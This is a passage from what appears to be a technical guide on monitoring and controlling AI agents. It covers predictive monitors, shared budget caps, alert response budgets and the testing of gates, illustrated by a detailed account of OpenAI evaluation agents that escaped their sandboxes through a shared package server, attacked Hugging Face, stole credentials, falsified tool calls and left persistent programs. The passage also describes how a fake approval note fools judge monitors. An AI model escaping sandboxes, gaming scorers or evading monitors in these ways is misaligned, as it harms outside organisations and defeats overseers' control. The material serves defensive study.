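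The published evidence for OpenAI's monitor is thin. The company added the new safeguards and replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. It doesn't give the number of replays, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. The model acts partly at random and OpenAI could not rebuild the environments perfectly, so the replays may not have reproduced the original behaviour. Without counts, readers can't tell how many replays actually tested the safeguards.

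The severity ratings may also be too lenient. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI has restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

### Predicting a violation

A household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. As with the 30-day deadline for paying invoices, a gate can't block the violation when it happens. The monitor has to act earlier, while the robot still has time to return, so it needs some estimate of how the run will continue.

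*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gets this estimate from records of earlier runs. An expert picks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The software counts how often each state followed each other state and turns the counts into probabilities. In one example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", or about 17%. The basic method also adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that a rare one doesn't get a probability of zero.

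The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. During a run, the monitor looks up the current state, calculates the probability of staying safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

In an invented chain for the accounts assistant, the assistant is "exposed" while its conversation contains both payroll data and text from an outsider. It is "unsafe" once it has sent a forbidden email.

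| From | To normal | To exposed | To unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Exposed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let $n_k$ and $e_k$ be the chances of reaching the unsafe state within $k$ steps from normal and from exposed. Both are zero for $k = 0$, and after that

$$n_{k+1} = 0.9\,n_k + 0.1\,e_k, \qquad e_{k+1} = 0.5\,n_k + 0.3\,e_k + 0.2.$$

| Steps ahead | From normal | From exposed |
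|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 26% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 28.8% |

A monitor that intervenes when the three-step risk exceeds 10% would pause the assistant as soon as it became exposed, before it had drafted any email. This chain has no state for finishing the job, so the assistant is certain to reach the unsafe state eventually, after 40 steps on average from the normal state. A monitor that looked ahead without limit would therefore raise an alarm at the start of every run.

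The calculation is reliable only if the runs used to learn the chain resemble the runs being monitored. Suppose the company learned the chain while all its invoices came from honest suppliers, and an attacker then starts sending invoices with hidden instructions. From the exposed state, the chance of a forbidden email at the next step might rise to 0.5 and the chance of returning to normal fall to 0.2. The true three-step risk from exposed would then be 70.5%, but the monitor would still calculate 28.8%. With a threshold of 30%, it would do nothing. Collecting more runs from honest suppliers would make the company more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

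The states can also leave out something important. In an example from Steinder and Franke, an agent reads an outdated memory record at step 3, which causes a failure at step 18. If the states don't record the age of what the agent has read, the chain gives the same risk whether or not the record was current.

Wang and colleagues tested their monitor on simulated driving and on household tasks. The method doesn't require a language model, and the driving software wasn't one. In all seven driving scenarios, the monitor warned before the car broke a traffic law or crashed. The longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but at a threshold that also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the threshold with no false alarms, the longest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead, and three of the seven came less than a second before the violation.

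The household agent used GPT-4o-mini. The threshold in this table is the lowest probability of staying safe that the monitor accepts.

| Response to a predicted violation | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run, threshold 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the run, threshold 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, threshold 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

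When the agent was warned, it completed almost as many tasks as under the lenient stopping rule, with half the unsafe behaviour. This worked with an agent that was trying to do its job and had overlooked a danger, but a hijacked agent might ignore the warning.

The learned probabilities also carry no guarantee. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario, but they calculate that keeping the estimated risk within 10 percentage points of the true risk with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and at least 530 for household tasks. Even that guarantee would assume that the states capture everything relevant. Kitchens and roads are also easier to describe with a few yes-or-no facts than a conversation about invoices is, so the company should use such a monitor for early warnings and keep its exact gates.

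### Two assistants and one cap

Suppose the company has so many invoices that it runs two copies of the assistant, each with its own gate and its own counter. The printer sends two invoices for $3,000, and each copy receives one. Each gate calculates

$$0 + 3{,}000 \le 5{,}000$$

and allows the payment. The printer receives $6,000. Making each check atomic doesn't help, because the gates use different totals. They would make the same mistake if the payments were hours apart.

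Control engineers have studied this kind of problem for decades. In *Think globally, act locally*, Rudie and Wonham (1992) consider several local supervisors that must together enforce a rule about a whole system. Each supervisor can observe some events and block some. They give an exact condition, called co-observability, for when this is possible. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) explain that each supervisor decides independently whether to allow the next action, and a central authority combines their decisions. The condition holds if the combined decision is always correct.

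In the simplest version, any supervisor may block an action that is under its control. Take a history $h$ that obeys the rule and an action $a$ that would break it. Some supervisor $i$ that can block $a$ must then be able to tell that blocking is right. For every other rule-abiding history $h'$ after which $a$ could occur,

$$\text{obs}_i(h') = \text{obs}_i(h) \;\Rightarrow\; a \text{ would also break the rule after } h'.$$

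Rule A fails this test. Only the second copy's gate can block the second copy's payment, and it can observe only the same information whether the first copy has paid the printer $3,000 or nothing, even though the second copy's payment breaks the rule in just one of those cases. Rule C passes if both gates receive the user's withdrawal at once, because each can then decide about its own copy's messages without any information about the other.

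The gates could communicate with each other. Komenda and Masopust note in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control* that some problems have no solution unless the supervisors share their observations. But according to Wonham and colleagues, deciding which supervisors should send messages to which others, and when, is extremely difficult in general because each message affects later decisions. If messages can arrive late, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether suitable supervisors exist. The company's case is easy because its gates need to share only the printer's total.

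Communication can only pool what the gates have observed. Heng tested this with a language model that had to name the current version of a setting that three teams kept changing. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last change. When it could not, it solved between 12 and 17, close to the one in three expected from guessing, even with more reasoning, reviewer roles or majority votes. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40. Similarly, if an employee pays the printer by hand on the bank's website, the two gates cannot discover the payment by sharing what they have observed.

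### Who keeps the count

The company can give both gates a shared counter that checks and updates the printer's total in one step. The first $3,000 payment goes through and the second does not. If the counter stops responding, both gates have to stop paying.

The counter has to be able to refuse payments. Showing the agents the total is much weaker. Heng gave teams of three agents a joint limit of 20 command runs. The teams exceeded it in all five trials when they couldn't see the live count, and in four out of five when they could. When the harness kept the count and refused the 21st command, every trial stopped at 20. Five trials are too few to tell whether seeing the count helped, but the last result hardly depends on the number of trials, because the harness made a 21st command impossible.

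The one-step update matters just as much. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues cases in which agents overspent on model usage, and 11 entries involve work that an agent delegated to others. In a reproduction of this failure, several sub-agents that checked the same budget without a lock overspent in all 30 trials, but they never overspent with a properly locked counter.

Alternatively, the company can divide the cap between the copies, so that they don't have to communicate before each payment. If copy $i$ has a quota $B_i$, then

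$$B_1 + B_2 = 5{,}000$$

keeps the printer's total within the cap. With $2,500 each, however, neither copy could pay a $3,000 invoice, even if the other had paid nothing. Khan's software makes such a division hard to get wrong. Splitting a budget uses up the original, and a program that tries to spend the original afterwards won't compile. For rule A, it may be simpler to assign each supplier to one copy. That copy's gate then has the supplier's whole total, and the two-copy problem disappears.

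The company can also rely on the bank's daily limit for each payee, if the bank offers one. Of these remedies, only the bank's limit also covers payments made outside the gates, such as those the employee makes on the website.

Some costs aren't known in advance. The price of a model call depends on how much the model writes, and the dollar cost of an invoice in euros may depend on a later exchange rate. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes checking a budget from reserving part of it. A check finds that enough money is left but holds none of it, while a reservation sets aside the largest possible cost until the actual cost is known. Two agents can both pass a check for the same last $3,000, but only one can reserve it. If nobody can establish the actual cost, the system charges the maximum. It also charges every cost to the agent that incurred it and to all the agents above it in the chain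 of delegation.

Reserving the maximum cost of a call leaves less of the budget for other agents. Khan's default estimates are four to six times the actual cost of a call, but they can be too low for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on output length doesn't cover.

### Delegation and shared memory

An agent can also pass work to a sub-agent, which makes it harder to establish who did what. Barke and Murali show that two reasonable logs of the same run can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose an agent must lock an invoice before working on it, and no agent may lock it again until it has been released. The assistant locks the invoice and hands it to a sub-agent, which locks it too. If the log records the assistant's release at the handover, the rule holds. If it records the release after the sub-agent has finished, the invoice appears to have been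 locked twice without a release in between. The company has to decide which moment counts as the release before it can rely on a monitor for this rule.

Barke and Murali list a rule that a sub-agent may start with no more permissions than its parent has. This isn't enough for rule C, because the sub-agent keeps those permissions even if the user withdraws access an hour later. The withdrawal has to reach every agent further down the chain. Steinder and Franke point out that nobody can draw this chain in advance, because the model decides during the run which sub-agents to start. The harness therefore has to record each one as it starts.

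Messages between agents can carry hidden instructions too. Instructions in an invoice might hijack the sub-agent that reads it, and the sub-agent's report might then hijack the assistant. A monitor that trusts every message from the company's own agents would miss this, so the sub-agent's report should keep the invoice's "untrusted" label.

Shared memory connects runs that never exchange a message. On Monday, one run opens the payroll sheet and saves a note on staff costs. On Tuesday, another run reads the note and emails it to the auditor. Tuesday's run never opened the payroll sheet, so a monitor that starts afresh with each run has no basis for flagging the email. The memory store has to save the payroll label with the note, and the harness has to restore it when a run reads the note. If a malicious invoice causes a run to save a false note on Monday, that note needs a label marking its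 untrusted source, saved and restored in the same way. Otherwise, by Tuesday it will look like the company's own data.

Agents can also act on a record that has changed since they read it. Heng's harness stores the version of each record that an agent read and blocks an action if a newer version exists. In a related test, someone undid an agent's change without notifying it. With policy checks only at each call, the agents scored 0.07 out of 1 because they treated the job as finished. When the harness notified them of the reversal, they scored 1.

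Records held by several agents may also conflict even when no two of them do. One agent has noted that Quick Print and QP Ltd are the same firm, another that QP Ltd owns account 20447193, and a third that this account does not belong to Quick Print. Any two of these notes can be true together, but all three can't. Rule A's cap applies to each recipient, so applying it requires knowing whether the account belongs to Quick Print. In Heng's tests, agents with separate views created hidden conflicts in 9 of 40 merged sets of records. Pairwise checks detected none of them, and a check across the whole network removed all nine. If every agent takes its supplier details from one register, comparing each agent's records with the register is enough.

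Agents may also find channels that nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did before the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Any folder, calendar or mailbox that two runs can write to could serve as one. The company can give each run its own folder and keep its counters and labels by recipient and document, so they don't reset when a new run starts.

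## Acting on alerts before harm is done

When a monitor that isn't a gate raises an alarm, a person or another system still has to act on it. If the alarm goes off at 2:00 and the payroll data will leave at 2:01, the company has one minute to stop the transfer. A guarantee about effects therefore has to cover the response as well as the monitor.

### The time budget

A response comes in time if

$$t_{\text{observe}} + t_{\text{verdict}} + t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

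An alert can prevent harm only if five delays add up to less than the time between the first event the monitor could recognise as dangerous and the harm itself. These are the times it takes for the record of that event to reach the monitor, for the monitor to reach a verdict, for the alert to reach a person, for the person to decide, and for the stop to work.

Suppose a script copies salaries into an attachment and the assistant emails it to an outsider 40 seconds later. With invented but plausible delays, the budget looks like this:

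| Step | A person decides, then the run stops | Software pauses the run, then a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Record reaches the monitor | 2 s | 2 s |
| Monitor reaches a verdict | 3 s | 3 s |
| Alert reaches a person | 5 s | Not counted |
| Person decides | 300 s | Not counted |
| Stop takes effect | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 315 s | 10 s |

Only the automatic pause happens within the 40 seconds. The person still needs five minutes, but the run is paused during that time, so the delay no longer gives the harm time to happen. A faster judge would hardly help in the first case, because the person accounts for almost all of the delay.

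The company can also lengthen the time on the right. If the mail server holds every email to an outsider for ten minutes, the person has time to decide even without a pause. A bank that lets customers cancel a payment within an hour has the same effect on rule A.

The time budget has to cover unusually long delays, not just average ones. A reviewer who usually answers in five minutes may take ten hours on a Saturday night. Stopping a run can also take longer than expected, because ending the agent may leave its scripts and sub-agents running and its queued emails still set to send. Stopping a run reliably also requires revoking its credentials and closing its network connections.

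### Blocking, pausing and reviewing afterwards

A gate that holds every effect until it reaches a decision always meets the time budget, but it delays every action. A judge that takes three seconds per call adds ten minutes to a run of 200 calls. If the judge crashes, the gate has to block every action until the judge recovers.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a Partnership on AI report by researchers from universities, companies and civil society, gives three factors that determine whether this tradeoff is worthwhile: the stakes of the agent's actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and what the agent's tools and memory allow it to do. The report classes financial transfers, deletions and messages as irreversible, and work in a sandbox as reversible. Actions through an outside service fall in between, because the service determines what can be undone. By these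 standards, most of what the accounts assistant does outside its sandbox is irreversible. The printer might return an overpayment, but the company can't count on it.

| Response | When harm can still happen | Suitable for | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block in line | Only if the gate wrongly allows the action | Payments, emails to outsiders, deletions | A delay on every action, and false blocks |
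| Pause the run | Until the pause takes effect | A suspicious series of steps that has not yet reached an irreversible one | Interrupted work and reviewers' time |
| Review afterwards | At any time before the review | Drafts, edits in the sandbox, patterns across many runs | Harm remains until someone repairs it |

OpenAI's trajectory monitor for long runs pauses the agent when it raises an alert. A pause can cause problems if it falls between paying an invoice and recording the payment, because the agent may pay again when it resumes. The harness should finish recording the current step before pausing the agent.

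AI companies also review their internal agents' completed actions. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how a monitoring model reads the transcripts and flags suspicious activity for human reviewers, who assess it and decide how to respond.

A violation can drop out at every step of this process. Suppose the company monitors 90% of its runs, the monitor flags 90% of the violations in them, a filter for likely false alarms passes on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 85% of what they receive. The share that leads to action is

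$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.85 \approx 0.55,$$

although the monitor alone catches 90%. GovAI, a research organisation, points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

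GovAI also asks companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection. A nightly review at midnight would start, on average, 12 hours after the attack.

### How many alerts people can handle

Say the assistant takes 2,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of them, or 40 a day. If a real violation happens once in a five-day week, the reviewer has to read about 200 alerts to find it. At ten minutes each, 40 alerts take six hours and forty minutes a day.

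One reviewer seems to be enough, since 40 alerts in an eight-hour day is five an hour and the reviewer can handle six. But alerts arrive unevenly, and a queue forms. A standard model from queueing theory assumes that alerts arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average. If $\lambda$ alerts arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle $\mu$ per hour, the average time from alert to decision is

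$$\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda} \text{ hours},$$

and the share of decisions that take longer than $t$ hours is $e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$. With $\mu = 6$:

| Alerts per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Decisions that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 61% |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 78% |

A company that wants quick decisions has to pay for reviewers who are idle much of the time. The model also assumes that reviewers give the fortieth alert as much care as the first, which is doubtful given how readily Claude Code's users approved requests.

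The company can save capacity by pausing only for some alerts. A pause is worthwhile when $pL > C$, where $p$ is the chance that the alert is real, $L$ is the loss that the pause would prevent and $C$ is the cost of the pause. If one alert in 201 is real and a leak would cost $20,000, $pL$ is about $100, which is probably more than a short pause costs. For a $500 overpayment, $pL$ is at most $2.50, so that alert can wait until the evening.

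A real attack can produce far more material than people can read quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, in about 6,280 clusters, according to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). At one minute per cluster, one person would need about 105 hours to review them.

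Hugging Face used language models for this work and finished in hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It first tried hosted commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the logs because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. The accounts company should check whether its analysis tools accept such logs before an incident occurs.

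Models are also unreliable reviewers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the same incident. Two staff members of METR (a research organisation that evaluates AI models) and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so reading that much of every transcript would take more than 30 working years.

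METR delegated most of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits. The model made errors that METR didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not explicitly say that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its account was misleading.

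### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether agents can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work separately. But they shared a server for installing software packages, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were looking for ways to get a passing score, often on tasks that were impossible to solve as intended.

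The next table lists what each side could observe and what it did. It draws on OpenAI's 26 August technical report and Hugging Face's accounts. All times are in UTC.

| Date | What was observable | Who observed it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal OpenAI team | No effective escalation |
| 27 June | Unusual scanning inside the research network | OpenAI's security tool, then its on-call staff, who traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | Staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
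| 5 July | An outage of the package server and signs of an intruder with administrator rights | OpenAI's incident responders | They took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Renewed internet access, a new message board, and Hugging Face users' credentials posted on it | Recorded on OpenAI's systems, but no alarm reached responders | None |
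| 11–13 July | Agents taking data and running code on Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's security tools | Its team cut off access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure, with the attacker's model unknown | Everyone | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the package server's credentials | OpenAI's security tool | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation |
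| 20 July | The same stolen credentials in both companies' investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and disclosed this on 21 July |

OpenAI initially had time to act. The first leak from Hugging Face, on 11 July, came about 46 days after the observation in late May and 14 days after the alert of 27 June. The on-call staff had identified the message board, but OpenAI reports that leaders responsible for incident response on 5 July were not aware of the board or its significance. Two groups of employees had the information, but it did not reach the people deciding whether evaluations could resume.

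The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the routes that OpenAI knew about but did not change the agents' behaviour. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server were blocked. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. A monitor should count blocked attempts, because they are a sign that something is looking for a way out.

Hugging Face also had warnings. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT firm's summary, several security tools produced signals, but nobody combined them or raised their severity during the attack. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it detected the attack by correlating signals, so that step seems to have come late. About 58 hours passed between the first confirmed leak and the last recorded action. Part of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has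 since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

On 19 July, by contrast, OpenAI acted on the alert but not fast enough. The alert came at 12:03. Two hours and 40 minutes later, at 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from a credential store, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool's own sensors. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

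Completing the stop took much longer. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. OpenAI reported that the affected model family's workloads were shut down by 23 July, then found and stopped another version on 29 July. METR also describes programs that agents set up to send information back to the board after the agents had finished, so stopping every agent would not have stopped all of their effects.

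Neither company could explain the attack from its own records. Hugging Face had a record of the actions but did not know whose model was responsible, while OpenAI had the agents' reasoning but had not connected it to the intrusion. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

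### Whether an earlier alarm would have helped

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI argues that the monitoring it has since introduced would have changed the outcome. It claims that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

This is OpenAI's own retrospective judgement. The company had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's ability to find this kind of behaviour, so detecting the same incident is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, which would indicate how many other alerts would also have needed attention. METR did not check the claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside its agreed scope.

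Still, the claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and about attacking an outside company. METR reports that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls the agents had falsified, but all the cases it found were small tests. Some doubt remains about what a monitor would have read. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, whereas METR found altered outputs in the transcripts it received. They may mean different logs.

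An alarm also helps only if it leads to a stop, and the one on 27 June did not. OpenAI has changed its rules to address this. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the responders must then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody responds.

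These rules require a justification for continuing rather than for stopping, which is sensible when harm is irreversible, but they can still allow an hour to respond. Noze counts 7,677 recovered actions on 11 July, an average of about 320 an hour. Only 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face, its credentials appeared on the agents' message board. Responding within an hour would have been soon enough if the alarm had come a day earlier, but too late if the leak itself had triggered it.

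### Other incidents and the California lawsuit

Anthropic disclosed a related failure on 30 July. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The models were supposed to attack only test targets.

In another case, agents gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June. The company running them learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. An alarm system that reacts in 30 minutes does not help during the weeks when an incident goes undetected.

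Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports that Fortune, in an article of 16 October, counted more than 100 incidents in which agents from major laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including US government websites.

California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the threat was foreseeable and that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safeguards. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News, the complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. No court has yet tested these allegations.

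### Where the monitoring failed

The incidents involve four different faults, and the Hugging Face attack involved all of them.

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| No sensor at the relevant point | OpenAI's reasoning monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these evaluations |
| Sensor switched off | OpenAI disabled its production classifiers for the evaluations, to measure what the models could do |
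| False assumption about isolation | OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the shared package server did; Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations could reach real organisations |
| Alert without timely action | OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June and its response on 19 July was slow; Hugging Face did not combine its early signals |

The dates of the Medicare case fit either a missing sensor or a very late review, and do not settle which it was.

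The assumption that the sandbox was isolated may have contributed to the other faults. If agents can't leave the sandbox, disabling a classifier seems harmless, monitoring their reasoning seems unnecessary, and an alert about activity inside the network doesn't seem urgent. OpenAI had a good reason to disable its classifiers, since a blocked model can't show its full ability. But disabling them made the sandbox the main protection, so OpenAI should have added monitoring around it.

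Each fault needs its own remedy. On 27 June, OpenAI already had the alert and knew its source, so a new sensor would not have helped. For an alert like that, the accounts company needs a named person with the authority to stop the assistant, a default action if that person doesn't answer, and conditions for starting it again. To catch a false assumption about isolation, the company needs to test from inside the sandbox, for example with a harmless script that tries to reach the bank by every available route, including through shared services.

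### What incident reports leave out

OpenAI's technical report does not explain why the on-call staff decided on 27 June that the evaluation could continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the report for leaving out the employees' reasoning entirely. Without it, other companies can't tell whether the staff lacked information, lacked authority or made a judgement that seemed sound at the time.

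METR's investigation was independent, but OpenAI set its dates and could redact non-public information. METR attests that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings. The investigators had no access to the main model, so they couldn't test how it would behave in similar situations.

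Reports also cover only failures that someone noticed and disclosed. Let $N$ be the number of attempts at a harmful action, $s$ the share that monitors stop, and $d$ the share of the rest that someone notices and reports. The number of reported incidents is

$$R = N(1-s)d.$$

Very different situations can produce the same ten reports:

| Attempts | Share stopped | Share of the rest reported | Harmful actions that happened | Reports |
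|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

The number of reports isn't enough to tell whether monitors are good or missing. It may even rise when monitoring improves, because people notice more of what was already happening. The accounts company can count the attempts its gate stopped, since the gate logs every refusal. To estimate how many violations it missed, the company has to plant some itself and check how many are found.

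## Testing the monitors and writing the certificate

The company can test its gates and sensors before relying on them by planting harmless violations. The tests have to cover every route to an effect, because a gate that works perfectly on the bank tool doesn't stop a payment made through a browser. The company can then use the results to write down what it guarantees and for how long.

### Testing every route to an effect

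The test procedure has five steps:

1. List every path by which a payment, an email or any other message could leave the company.
2. Trigger a harmless test action on each path.
3. Compare the monitor's record with a receipt from an independent source.
4. Switch off each sensor and check whether anyone notices.
5. Repeat the tests after any change of model, tool or permission.

It is safer to build the list from credentials and connections than from the tools the assistant is supposed to use. Anything that holds a bank password, a mail login or an open route to the internet belongs on it. The company's tests might include these:

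| Path | Test action | Correct outcome | Independent receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tool | Pay $5,000 to a second account that the company owns, then propose one more dollar | Gate allows the first payment and refuses the second | Bank's ledger |
| Script | Contact a web server that the company runs elsewhere | Network exit blocks the connection | Server's own log |
| Browser | Try to open the bank's payment page | Bank asks for a login that the browser doesn't have | Bank's login history |
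| Email tool | Send a payroll sheet of invented employees to an off-list mailbox that the company owns | Gate blocks the email | The mailbox |
| Sub-agent | Withdraw access, then tell the sub-agent to email the same mailbox | Gate blocks the email | The mailbox |

Some tests should involve permitted actions, such as the first $5,000, because if every test ends with an empty ledger, the payment tool may be broken. If a payment is in the ledger but not in the gate's log, the gate does not cover that path.

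A tester can check the gates on rules A and C by sending them tool calls directly, without the model, because those gates decide from the call and their own stored data. Tests of a reasoning monitor need the model, which may behave differently if it recognises a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes an OpenAI proposal that developers should track how often models recognise tests and should set blocking thresholds.

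The list of paths will omit any route that nobody thought of. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI looks for such routes by having teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI also recommends attacking every service a model could touch in training, such as an internet cache. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped through a shared service of this kind. The accounts company could give a coding agent an afternoon to try to reach a test server from inside the sandbox by any means. If the agent fails, that is only weak evidence that a more capable model would fail too.

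For the fourth step, the company might switch off the collector at the network exit for ten minutes while a script makes harmless connections. If nobody receives an alert, an empty log from that collector on any other day is weak evidence that no connections were made. When the company switches off a gate, the payments should stop. OpenAI built this behaviour into Control Room, which it introduced in November 2026 to authorise every request for model output in its research infrastructure. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that all requests fail if Control Room becomes unavailable. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this protection covered frontier research first, with the rest to follow within days, and that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system.

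A test of a stop should check for continuing effects as well as model output. Control Room cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may continue. CIOL also reports that OpenAI has disclosed no independent performance results and no figures for how often it has stopped jobs. After stopping the assistant, the accounts company should check whether queued emails are still sent.

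A new finding about a model can make existing coverage inadequate even if no software changes. In August 2026, OpenAI required monitoring of all tool-using training and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement to all Astra use involving tools after determining on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered. The accounts company needs to retest the judge and the sandbox when it adopts a new model, and to list the paths again when it adds a tool or permission.

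### What 300 tests without a miss can show

Suppose the company plants 300 forbidden emails and the gate catches them all. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If a monitor has no misses in 300 tests, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. For any large number $n$ of tests without a miss, the limit is approximately $3/n$. One miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to about 2.1%.

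The limit applies to emails like those tested. If the 300 emails were 30 documents sent ten times each, and the judge treated all copies of a document alike, the company would have only 30 independent tests and a limit of 9.5%. If the tests are spread evenly over five routes for personal data (email text, attachments, web posts by scripts, payment references and messages from sub-agents), the pooled limit of 1% holds for that mix, but an attacker can choose the weakest route. With 60 tests on each route, the limit for any one route is 4.9%. To be 95% confident about all five at once, the company has to use a limit of 7.4% for each.

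An attacker can also change the text the judges read. Ray added a 16-token note that claimed an administrator's approval, leaving the underlying request and its label unchanged. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The effect on the other three was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Ray gives a formula for what such attacks do to a calibrated guarantee. If the company has limited leaks to a share $\delta$ of runs, a run has $H$ judged steps, and an attack can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$, the limit becomes

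$$\min\{1,\ \delta + H\eta\}.$$

With a 5% limit, two judged emails per run and a rise of 20 percentage points, the result is 45%. The true $\eta$ could be higher, because Ray tried one note at one threshold and a determined attacker would try many. Testing 300 ordinary payroll emails would not reveal the rise.

Random tests are also a poor way to check rule A's gate, a short program whose faults are likely to lie in particular cases, such as a total of exactly $5,000, two proposals at the same instant, a payment at midnight or an amount in euros. Hundreds of ordinary invoices might include none of these, so the tester should construct each case.

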